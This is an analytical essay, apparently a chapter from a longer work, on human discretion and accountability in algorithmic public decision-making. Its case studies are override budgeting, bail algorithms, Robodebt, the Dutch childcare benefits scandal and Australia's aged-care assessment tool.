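An unspoken limit on overrides can lead a conscientious official to leave a known mistake uncorrected. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this problem using homeless services, where a caseworker decides which households get scarce transitional housing. A standing rule gives each place to the neediest household. The caseworker can override it for a household that would benefit more, but only *K* times in *T* decisions.

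An override used now is not available later, so the caseworker should use one only if the gain is at least as large as the value of saving it. The value of saving it is *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1), where *V*(*τ*, *k*) is the total benefit she can expect with *τ* decisions and *k* overrides left.

Suppose a worker has two decisions and one override left. Half of the time, the rule already gives the best result. Otherwise, an override would produce a gain of either 2 or 10, with equal probability. Saving the override for the last decision gives an expected gain of 0.5 × 6 = 3, so she should use it now for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. If every gain were 6, the average would be the same, but she should use the override at the first opportunity because waiting could not produce a larger gain.

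Pokharel and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For a broad class of distributions, how often the caseworker should override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, and multiplying all the gains by the same number does not change it. If a few cases would bring very large gains, she should save overrides for them, and if most gains are similar, she should use her overrides earlier.

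The paper compares the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis. The researchers had no list of rejected recommendations, so they inferred the usual rule from past decisions and counted departures from it as overrides. Some departures may therefore reflect facts missing from the data. Caseworkers made more overrides in favour of a type of housing when people had recently moved out of it. They also made more on Mondays and early in the financial year. The paper acknowledges that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the Monday peak.

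If Dray believed his manager would tolerate only three overrides a week, he might let Pell's refusal stand and save the override for a tenant who was about to lose her home. He would then sign the refusal knowing it was wrong. He might still have a justification, and much of the blame would belong to whoever made him ration corrections.

### What an override rate leaves out

Agencies can easily count overrides, but the count is a poor measure of how much control officials have. Suppose that a tool recommends investigating 100 families and is wrong about 20 of them. Officials in each of two offices override 30 of the 100 recommendations. In the first office they choose at random, so on average they correct 6 of the 20 mistakes and wrongly reject 24 of the 80 sound recommendations. In the second they correct 18 mistakes and wrongly reject 12 sound recommendations.

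An override rate near zero is just as ambiguous. Officials may be afraid to disagree with the score, or they may have checked every file and found nothing wrong. The Douglas County teams often reached a decision before they saw a score that matched it, so they had full control of those decisions without overriding anything.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' method is more informative because it compares what staff did when the score was right with what they did when it was wrong. An agency could use the same method without waiting for a fault by correcting the data, recalculating the scores and checking whether officials had noticed the errors. The agency would also need to ask officials whether they had ever signed a decision they believed was wrong, since Kawakami and colleagues learned about the pressure to agree only by talking to staff.

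Counting overrides makes even less sense for generative AI, which produces text instead of a score. An official who rewrites half of a draft has neither followed nor overridden it. Marta Choroszewicz, a researcher at the University of Eastern Finland, spent two and a half years studying three such tools in two Finnish organisations. The people who tested the tools knew little about how they had been developed, but had to learn by trial and error and watch for mistakes that looked convincing. Developers marketed immature tools as "sparring buddies", and the organisations assumed that the human user would remain responsible for the result.

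Choroszewicz argues that this put the testers in a moral crumple zone. They could reject any sentence, so they had more formal control than an official who cannot change a score, but they had to find the mistake first. From her fieldwork, she identifies the arrangements that shift the burden onto users, but she does not measure how many errors they missed or whether anyone punished them for one.

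Testers may also have little influence over whether a poor tool stays in use. Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2026), in *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum*, describe how public-sector generative AI projects survive setbacks. They studied a tool for claims specialists, whose work is similar to Dray's.

### Whether discretion improves decisions

A score may improve an official's decisions even if the official's overrides are worse than the recommendations they replace. Researchers have to test the effect of the score and the effect of the overrides separately.

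The evidence that a score can help officials is fairly good. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score as well as the usual records, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, and little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. That fall is stronger evidence of benefit than officials' agreement with a score, though some of it may be because children in foster care no longer lived with the people named in the earlier reports.

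The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025), another field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

The evidence on overrides is less encouraging. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Review of Economic Studies, 2025). Courts can see whether a released defendant commits an offence or misses a hearing, but not what a detained defendant would have done, so the researchers compared judges who received similar defendants but released different proportions of them.

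"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" reports that 90 per cent of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges did no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They were more likely than their colleagues to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to a striking event.

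These results are compatible with those from Allegheny County. The hotline staff there could hear the caller and read the original records, so they often had information that was missing from the tool's data. A judge who overrides a recommendation because of a vivid detail may only be giving extra weight to something the algorithm has already counted. Judges may also properly consider more than the risk of misconduct before trial, so an override that does poorly on this measure is not always a mistake.

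Pell's payslip showed Dray a fact that the tool had not taken into account, so he could not defend his signature by pointing out that most officials override badly. An agency could ask officials to name such a fact whenever they override a recommendation. It would also have to tell them what data the tool uses. Otherwise, they would make the same mistake as the Douglas County caseworker who attributed a score to a criminal record that was not in the tool's data.

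## Inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Hotline staff in Allegheny County could use their own evidence to challenge a wrong score. Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt, a scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, so that most cases would never reach an employee who could do this. Between 2015 and 2019 the department demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing.

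Robodebt matched tax records with benefit records and applied fixed rules to the differences. It did not use machine learning, and a clerk could have repeated its calculations by hand. Nobody involved could therefore claim, as the toymaker in Matthias's example might, that the software had learned to do something unforeseeable.

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. She reported in July 2023.

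### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian law based a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. According to Holmes's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), if these figures differed from the earnings a person had reported, the department told the person to go online and explain. If they didn't reply, or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly across the period the employer had given and recalculated the benefit.

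In this invented example, a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $150 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and loses 50 cents of it for each dollar above that. A worker earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives $500 a fortnight until the end of June. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the system spreads evenly over 26 fortnights.

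| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---:|---:|
| What she earned | 2,000 | 0 |
| What the system assumed she earned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 500 |
| Benefit the system would allow | not claimed | 75 |

The allowance is 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 75, so the system calculates an overpayment of 425 in each of 13 fortnights, or 5,525 in total. A 10 per cent penalty brings the bill to 6,077.50, although she owes nothing.

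The engineer made the same mistake with Joan Pell's holiday pay, over a shorter period. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and it would have cleared this worker if her employer had reported the exact dates of her job. It fails for people who move in and out of work, who are the people most likely to claim benefits for part of a year.

She could have defended herself with payslips, but the department was asking about pay from as long as five years earlier, and its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. She could also have gone online and truthfully confirmed that she had earned 26,000 that year. The system would then have averaged the figure and billed her, without having warned her that it would.

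Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The government eventually repaid 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, which presumably includes people who never paid the money demanded of them.

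### What staff knew and whom they told

The department had evidence that averaging was unreliable before the Cabinet approved the scheme. Its analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount officers had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of those differences may have been small, but speed alone does not justify a method whose results nearly always differ from those of a careful calculation.

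Some officials objected early. In *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Macdonald (2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch that devised Robodebt, was uneasy in 2014 about proposing it without testing.

In 2015, while staff were running a manual version of the scheme, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, became concerned that it did not gather enough information to investigate a discrepancy or calculate a debt properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then her assistant director and director, but the scheme went ahead. In January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor wrote to Campbell directly. Holmes found that Campbell's assurance was false and that she had failed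 to engage with Taylor's concerns.

Luke Baker, who reviewed decisions from 2014 to 2017, told the hearings that the debt team used to explain each debt. Under Robodebt that explanation was missing, and the way debts arose seemed to him "bizarre or magical". Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports that employees who raised concerns were told "over and over" that the system was working as intended. Taren Preston, a social worker in the department, described the attitude of senior employees as "so sad, too bad", according to Bannister's *‘So sad, too bad’ response to robodebt impacts*.

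Johnson (2023), in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*, describes anonymous submissions from staff who went further, claiming that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. These submissions are weaker evidence than Taylor's emails because the staff came forward after the scheme had become a national disgrace, when anyone who had worked on it would want to remember having opposed it.

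Lipsky doubted that supervisors could see the quality of front-line work. Under Robodebt, workers described it to their supervisors, who had reasons not to listen. The government had promised 1.7 billion dollars in savings from a package of measures, mostly from Robodebt. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of people did not respond to the department. Officials drafted a briefing for Campbell about this, but a manager stopped it. Holmes thought that either Campbell had preferred to hear the results orally or her staff had been afraid to give her bad news. In the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), Holmes recommended that the agency consult front-line staff when it designs a programme and give them a proper way to report problems.

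Taylor had no power to change the averaging rule, but she told people who did, which was about as much as someone in her position could do. The officers who noticed the same thing and kept quiet are harder to judge, partly because nobody knows how many there were.

Putting an officer back into the process did not solve the problem, because an officer who has to apply a bad rule gets no more accurate a result than a computer does. In early 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the department used averaging to calculate a debt. In the three financial years from July 2017, the department still used averaging for 52 to 66 per cent of its debt calculations.

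### Forums that did not stop the scheme

People who disputed their debts could appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department followed each ruling in the case concerned but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, which would have produced a ruling from a higher level. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so later claimants could not easily find the arguments that had succeeded.

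For the person who appealed, the tribunal's review was accountability in Bovens's sense. But the tribunal could decide only that person's case, and the mistake was in a rule that applied to everyone.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could look at the whole scheme. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, had advised that averaging might be inconsistent with that law. When the Ombudsman asked about the scheme's legality in 2017, officials first gave him only newer, more favourable advice. When he pressed for the 2014 advice, they falsely told him that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concern. He reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules followed the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

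Solicitors told the Department of Social Services in August 2018 that income averaging was unlawful. Their advice stayed in draft, and nobody acted on it. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, after two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not support a debt.

### The findings on six people

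In a sealed chapter of her report, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. One was Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when the Cabinet approved the scheme and later became prime minister. The others were senior public servants: Campbell, Catherine Halbert, Annette Musolino, Serena Wilson and Mark Withnell. The commission at first declined to investigate. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that the commission's inspector found this decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour then led a new investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, gives her findings.

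Kilgour found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had told two Social Services officials in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew that averaging was central to it. Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled, or tried to mislead, the Ombudsman in 2017. Kilgour found no corrupt conduct by the other four.

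She referred nobody for prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission can compel people to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use key admissions obtained this way against them, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The rule makes some sense if the public needs an explanation more than a conviction, but it also makes it hard for the forum best able to find out what happened to have anyone punished for it.

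Holmes and Kilgour disagreed about Morrison. In February 2015, Morrison had signed a document saying that the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal he took to the Cabinet in March said that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. Holmes concluded that Morrison had failed to ask the obvious question and so had allowed the Cabinet to be misled. Kilgour replied that the proposal was one of 51 from Morrison's portfolio, that ministers worked mainly from summaries by the finance department, and that he was entitled to rely on his officials. She thought that if he had asked, they would probably have told him that they now understood better how the scheme complied with the law.

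Morrison's position was a little like Martin Dray's. Both signed something other people had prepared, both had too much to read, and both had an earlier paper that contradicted the summary. Anyone who excuses the minister on these grounds should extend some of the same sympathy to the benefits officer, who had far less power to slow the work down. Kilgour's argument that asking would have made no difference is less persuasive. A written question would have required an official either to admit that the scheme still used averaging or to answer falsely in writing, and some people who will leave an awkward fact out of a document will not lie when asked about it.

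### Whether deception drew more blame than design

Both findings of corruption concern a false account given to someone entitled to the truth, not the choice to average people's income. Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, who worked on the idea from the beginning, believed that averaging was no different in principle from what officers had long done as a last resort. Holmes and Kilgour both accepted that this belief was honest. An honest belief that a method is lawful doesn't make it accurate, and the department had its own figures on accuracy.

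The pattern partly reflects the question Kilgour had to answer, which was whether six people had been corrupt. She wrote that serious maladministration often falls outside the legal definition of corruption. The factors she listed as contributing to Withnell's conduct nevertheless resemble those Lipsky describes. They include the branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, its failure to involve lawyers properly, an unrealistic timetable, and a superior who put unreasonable pressure on her staff.

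Deception is also easier to attribute to a person than bad design is. An investigator can establish who made a false statement and when, and compare it with what that person knew. A bad design emerges from meetings in which each person contributes a little and assumes that someone else has checked the rest. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the settlement of the victims' class action, said that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that it was another matter to prove they knew the scheme was unlawful. A corruption law that requires dishonesty will not cover most people whose fault was ignorance they should have corrected.

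This leaves out a large part of what was wrong. If Withnell had told everyone about the averaging, and parliament had passed a law permitting it for past years, nobody would have deceived anyone, but the worker in the example would still have received a bill for 6,077.50.

Investigators with a broader standard found more people at fault. The code of conduct for Australian public servants requires care and diligence as well as honesty. SBS reported that inquiries under the code found Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, in breach, along with ten others whom the public service commission did not name. The inquiries also faulted how people ran the scheme, criticising intimidating leadership and senior staff who deflected accountability after giving junior staff unmanageable amounts of work.

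According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary*, Holmes referred officials for these inquiries only if they could still face a sanction. At first this meant current employees, so officials who had retired were not referred, even if they had done the same thing as colleagues who stayed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settles the amount later. During the 2010s it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes or jobs. Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the authorities have since recognised many more.

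Most of the financial ruin in the Dutch case came from a repayment rule that did not depend on software. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their whole share, the tax administration withdrew the benefit for the entire year. Suppose childcare costs 10,000 euros, the benefit covers 80 per cent and the parent owes the other 2,000, but can prove payment of only 1,500. The tax administration would reclaim the full 8,000 euros of benefit. A proportionate rule would count 9,500 euros of the cost, allow a benefit of 7,600 and reclaim 400.

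From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a risk model, trained on past applications, to score how likely each new application was to contain errors. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the reviewing officials received no information about why the model had given a family a high score.

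Dutch officials were in much the same position as Baker, who had debts to review and no account of how they had arisen. The officials could look for missing receipts, and complicated childcare records were often incomplete. But they couldn't tell whether the model had selected a family because of a suspicious claim or because of nationality. If officials look hardest at foreign parents and then apply a rule under which a small gap in the records costs 8,000 euros, foreign parents will suffer most, even if every official applies the rule identically to each file.

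The model accounts for only part of the scandal, because many families came under suspicion without it. In the best-known case, a fraud team investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven in 2014 and stopped payments to about 300 of its clients.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated how officials had used personal data and found in July 2020 that the tax administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the administration 2.75 million euros. In April 2022 it imposed another fine, of 3.7 million euros, for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and reported that the tax administration had told staff to consider people's nationality and appearance when judging the risk of fraud. The fines went to the treasury, so one part of the state paid another. They established publicly that the agency had broken the law, but they can't have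 hurt anyone who had chosen the indicators.

A committee of the Dutch parliament held hearings in November 2020 and reported a month later in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). It concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament for passing a harsh law and demanding toughness on fraud, the tax administration for applying that law without regard to individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding the result for years. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), also faulted the legislature, the government and the courts.

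Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for benefits, had already resigned in December 2019. Eric Wiebes, who had held the same post earlier, left the government on the day it resigned, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, had resigned as Labour Party leader the day before. Prosecutors decided that month not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration.

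In Bovens's terms, the people at the top answered for everyone below them. How much this hurt them is debatable. An election was due in March anyway, Rutte's party won it, and he became prime minister again. The government promised at least 30,000 euros to each parent it had wronged, which probably mattered more to most parents than who sat in the cabinet.

### Where responsibility was lost

In Australia, Social Services understood the law and Human Services was building the system, so each department needed what the other knew. Withnell's false assurance gave his counterparts a reason to stop objecting. The plan still relied on income averaging, but the documents no longer mentioned it, so a reader of the Cabinet proposal could not have objected to it without already knowing it was there.

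The Dutch repayment rule was public. Officials could cite judgments of the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, and the judges could cite the statute. Members of parliament could assume that officials and courts would handle hard cases sensibly. In October 2019 the Council of State decided that the law allowed proportionate repayment after all, although the legislature had not changed it. The discretion had existed for years while each institution told the others that it did not. The welfare workers Lipsky described said "It's the law" to claimants, which denied their own discretion in the same way on a smaller scale.

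This difference may help explain why only the Australian inquiries found named officials corrupt. When a harsh policy is public and the courts approve it, the people who carry it out have little need to lie. But Dutch officials were not always candid, and the parliamentary committee strongly criticised the information that the authorities gave to parliament and the courts. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, advised in an internal memo that the agency had treated the Eindhoven parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. A Dutch investigator with Kilgour's mandate might well have found cases against individual officials worth pursuing.

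Neither country made scapegoats of its front-line staff, contrary to what Elish's moral crumple zone would suggest. As with Flight 447, the official inquiries had time to trace decisions up the hierarchy. Claimants were also available to blame. For as long as the schemes ran, the authorities held them responsible for the discrepancies and required them to prove otherwise with old payslips or childcare receipts.

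### The limits of hindsight and mandate

Holmes and Kilgour had many of the same documents and could question many of the same people, but they differed about who had known what. Holmes found that Halbert had knowingly misled the Ombudsman and that Campbell had stayed silent about a misleading Cabinet proposal. Kilgour found neither woman corrupt. They applied different tests, so both may be right about much of this, but they also disagreed about facts. Holmes found that officials had seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and then usually with the recipient's agreement. Kilgour heard evidence that officers had long used averaging as a last resort, when they had looked for better information and found none.

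Some gaps in the evidence will remain. Holmes remarked that she had so little direct evidence that she had to rely heavily on emails and briefs, which record only what people were willing to write down. Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary who put pressure on Withnell's team, died before the hearings began and could not give her side.

Inquiries also have to guess what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Kilgour thought it very likely that competent independent legal advice in 2015 would have stopped the scheme or forced a change in the law. But Social Services got such advice in 2018 and did not act on it for more than a year. Kilgour's answer, a good one, is to attach the advice to the proposal so that ministers see it. Still, the record suggests that the department had too few people willing to act on legal advice, and a rule requiring more advice would not help if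 nobody read it.

Mandates also determine what investigators look for. Kilgour examined only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 and the conduct of six people. Holmes left parliament and the voters to judge the wider responsibility of Marise Payne, the minister for human services in 2015. The Dutch data protection authority could punish the use of nationality in the risk model, but the repayment rule was outside its remit. None of these inquiries established how many Dutch families would have escaped harm without the model, because that would require comparing flagged families with similar families that the model did not flag.

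It is hard to judge how Taylor's warning looked when it arrived, because everyone who reads her emails now knows that she was right. A manager in 2016 also received complaints about programmes that turned out to work, and no inquiry has counted those. If nine in ten such complaints come to nothing, ignoring one is a more ordinary failing than it appears in the royal commission's report. That is a poor defence for a department that had compared averaged debts with manual ones in 2014 and found that they almost never matched, though it would be a fair one for a manager who had only Taylor's word.

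## Australia's aged-care assessment tool, whose results assessors cannot change

Since 1 November 2025 the Integrated Assessment Tool has set how much the Australian government will pay towards an older person's care at home. The people who interview applicants and sign the decisions cannot substitute a different funding level, even when they think the result is plainly wrong. The funding rules are part of the law, so an official who departs from them acts unlawfully. Robodebt, by contrast, was unlawful because officials averaged people's income without authority from the statute.

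The tool applies fixed rules. When a reporter asked about AI, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing said it was not aware of any AI in these assessments, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*.

### From the interview to the funding class

An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers. The interview can take three hours if the person's needs are complex, and assessors conduct about 24 per cent of assessments by phone. Assessors work for organisations that share 1.5 billion Australian dollars in five-year contracts, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO).

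The algorithm uses her answers in three layers. It starts with what the person can do, such as walking, bathing and cooking, and then considers how far other people already meet the person's needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", such as poor eyesight, mental illness or the lack of a carer. The person is then found ineligible, qualifies for a basic programme of home help, or is placed in one of eight classes of a larger programme, Support at Home. Each class has a budget. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait for the money.

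The assessment delegate, not the assessor, is the legal decision-maker and approves the services and the class. Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) say that delegates must follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and that the department reads these criteria as permitting only the class the algorithm produces. At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a departmental official, called the delegate "a point of check and balance" who makes sure that assessors have filled in the tool properly. She said that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials could not say how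 often delegates had challenged a result.

The software still has a working override button, which assessors need to recommend certain other services, such as end-of-life care or a nursing home without home help. They could also use it to move someone from class 5 to class 6, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) calls this unlawful and tells delegates not to approve it. Assessors therefore have no discretion over the class, even though the software gives them the means to change it.

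Assessors had expected more freedom. HelloCare (2025) reported that guidance from May 2025 let them accept or adjust the tool's results. But officials told the Senate hearing that the government had decided to remove this override while preparing its 2024–25 budget, before the guidance was issued.

### The judgement that remains

Suppose an assessor visits an 84-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. Most mornings he needs help to shower, but by the afternoon his tablets are working and he can manage alone. The assessor arrives at two o'clock and asks whether he can shower, and he truthfully says yes. She could record that he needs no help, or she could ask about the mornings and record that he needs some. If he is close to the boundary between two classes, her choice determines his funding.

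She can also describe his mornings in a free-text box. The algorithm ignores these boxes, but Atkinson said they help the assessor write a support plan, which sets out a person's goals and recommended services. A careful note could therefore improve how Hale spends his budget without increasing it.

Until mid-2026, an assessor could not reopen an assessment after finalising it, and a delegate who found a mistake had to request a correction within 42 days of the decision. Since 29 June 2026, a delegate has been able to return an assessment once so the assessor can correct errors, and can see the original result next to the revised one. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes Professor Kathy Eagar, a leading critic of the tool, who called this "a potential workaround" that spares the department from admitting a problem.

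The new procedure is useful for correcting genuine mistakes. It also lets a delegate who thinks class 4 is too low ask Kerr to reconsider the shower question and see whether the class rises. The saved form would not show whether she had corrected a mistake or changed a right answer. If she had missed the mornings, the delegate's request is good supervision. But if her first answer was right, she and the delegate are adjusting the facts to get the result they want, much like the hospital doctors in Lipsky's book who put outpatients on the admission list so that they could treat them.

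Hale can also ask the department to review the decision within 28 days. The reviewer presumably has to apply the same Rules, so a review should help most where an answer was wrong. Officials told the Senate hearing that the department had received about 800 requests, and that 24 of the first 181 completed reviews had changed the decision. Aged Care Guide later reported 92 decisions affirmed, 132 varied or set aside, 215 requests withdrawn and 102 without legal standing. Excluding the last two groups, reviewers changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions.

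Fifty-nine per cent is a high proportion, but it doesn't measure the tool's error rate. People who ask for a review mostly have some reason to think they will win, and a changed decision may reflect an assessor's mistake or new information. The 215 withdrawals are just as hard to interpret, since some people may have got what they needed another way and others may have given up.

### Consistency and limited money

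The department defends fixed results by arguing that the old system treated similar people differently. Mark Butler, the health minister, said that outcomes had "varied wildly" (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Minister Butler doorstop, Canberra*, 2026). Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate that about 20 to 25 per cent of the old home-care packages assessors approved in 2024–25 were at level four, the most generous, but that the share reached 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. He also said that people had accumulated 4 billion dollars in unspent funds, which he took as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

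These figures are consistent with his explanation but don't prove it. Applicants in one place may be older or sicker than in another, and people may leave money unspent because they can't find a care worker. Sending two assessors to the same applicants would have been a better test. Still, Pugh's concern is serious. Lipsky's Boston clerks showed what discretion over a scarce public service can lead to, and money given to someone who doesn't need it isn't available to the next person in the queue.

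The algorithm always gives the same class for the same answers, but two assessors may answer differently, so some of the old variation probably remains in the interviews. For example, an assessor who visits Hale at eight in the morning will find him in a different condition than Kerr did.

Sam Rae, the aged-care minister, defended the system in April 2026 by saying that a person always carries out the clinical assessment and that the automated part only applies the Rules (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Melbourne*, 2026). His description is accurate, but critics were objecting to the Rules themselves.

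The department also relies on the amount of data behind the algorithm. It collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023, and refined the algorithm with more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data, mainly to judge whether they were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. Its review did not cover whether the system could work without a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also noted that very few people took the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors to use them. This would be a good reason to check the results for people with dementia first.

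Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the tool combines 11 separate clinical instruments, so their errors compound. If each instrument gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 11 were right would be 0.95<sup>11</sup>, or about 57 per cent. This figure exaggerates the problem, because assessors seldom need all 11, errors can cancel out, and a small error often leaves the class unchanged. But nobody has published the study that would settle the matter, a comparison of the tool's results with the care people turned out to need.

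### The Ombudsman's report

On 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman published an investigation which found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results.

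The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was to give people a way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit these decisions.

The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had denied in an internal email that the algorithm was a black box and added that independent experts could examine it. The official was right that people inside the department could follow the calculation, but the same email acknowledged that the Rules did not contain the equations for the third layer, the compounding factors. An applicant whose class depended on those equations therefore could not check the result from the law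 alone. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

When the department cited its trial figures, the Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations had used earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation. For example, in a small 2022 trial with actors playing older people, assessors could still override the result.

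The findings concern how the department runs the system. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or measure how often people received wrong ones. The findings would still hold if the tool were right nearly every time, because no one would have the power to correct the few wrong results.

### The Senate, the government and January 2027

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override against the government's wishes. The Greens, the Coalition and Pocock sponsored it, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had understated a person's needs or priority. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which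 represents care providers, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Providers earn more when clients have larger budgets, and the examples can't show how often the tool is wrong, but there are enough of them to justify measuring its error rate.

The bill had not become law by late November, when a Senate committee published an interim report. The committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, and that the government review how much older people pay towards their own care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the law changed immediately and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. The tool can't be the whole cause of the delays, because ANAO counted about 113,150 people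 waiting for an assessment in October 2025, the month before the tool began to set funding. Their average wait was 53.5 days.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its narrower plan for complex cases. CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026) describes the plan, under which a clinical delegate refers a case to the department for review. The government expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets class and priority, which is due to be reported to parliament in the first half of 2027.

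### What Ann Kerr could be blamed for

Kerr is at fault if she knew that Parkinson's symptoms vary through the day and didn't ask about Hale's mornings. She controlled that answer and had the training to get it right. Her employer would share the fault if it had pushed her to hurry. In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026), two former assessors described poor training, corner-cutting and unrealistic targets. Two people who left their jobs unhappy may not be typical, but their complaints resemble the conditions Lipsky described in 1980.

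If Kerr answered every question correctly and the class was still too low, she isn't to blame for the class. She might be to blame for something smaller, such as not telling Hale he could ask for a review. She can't change the outcome, but she can alert the delegate or the department, just as Gardner's falling man could at least shout a warning.

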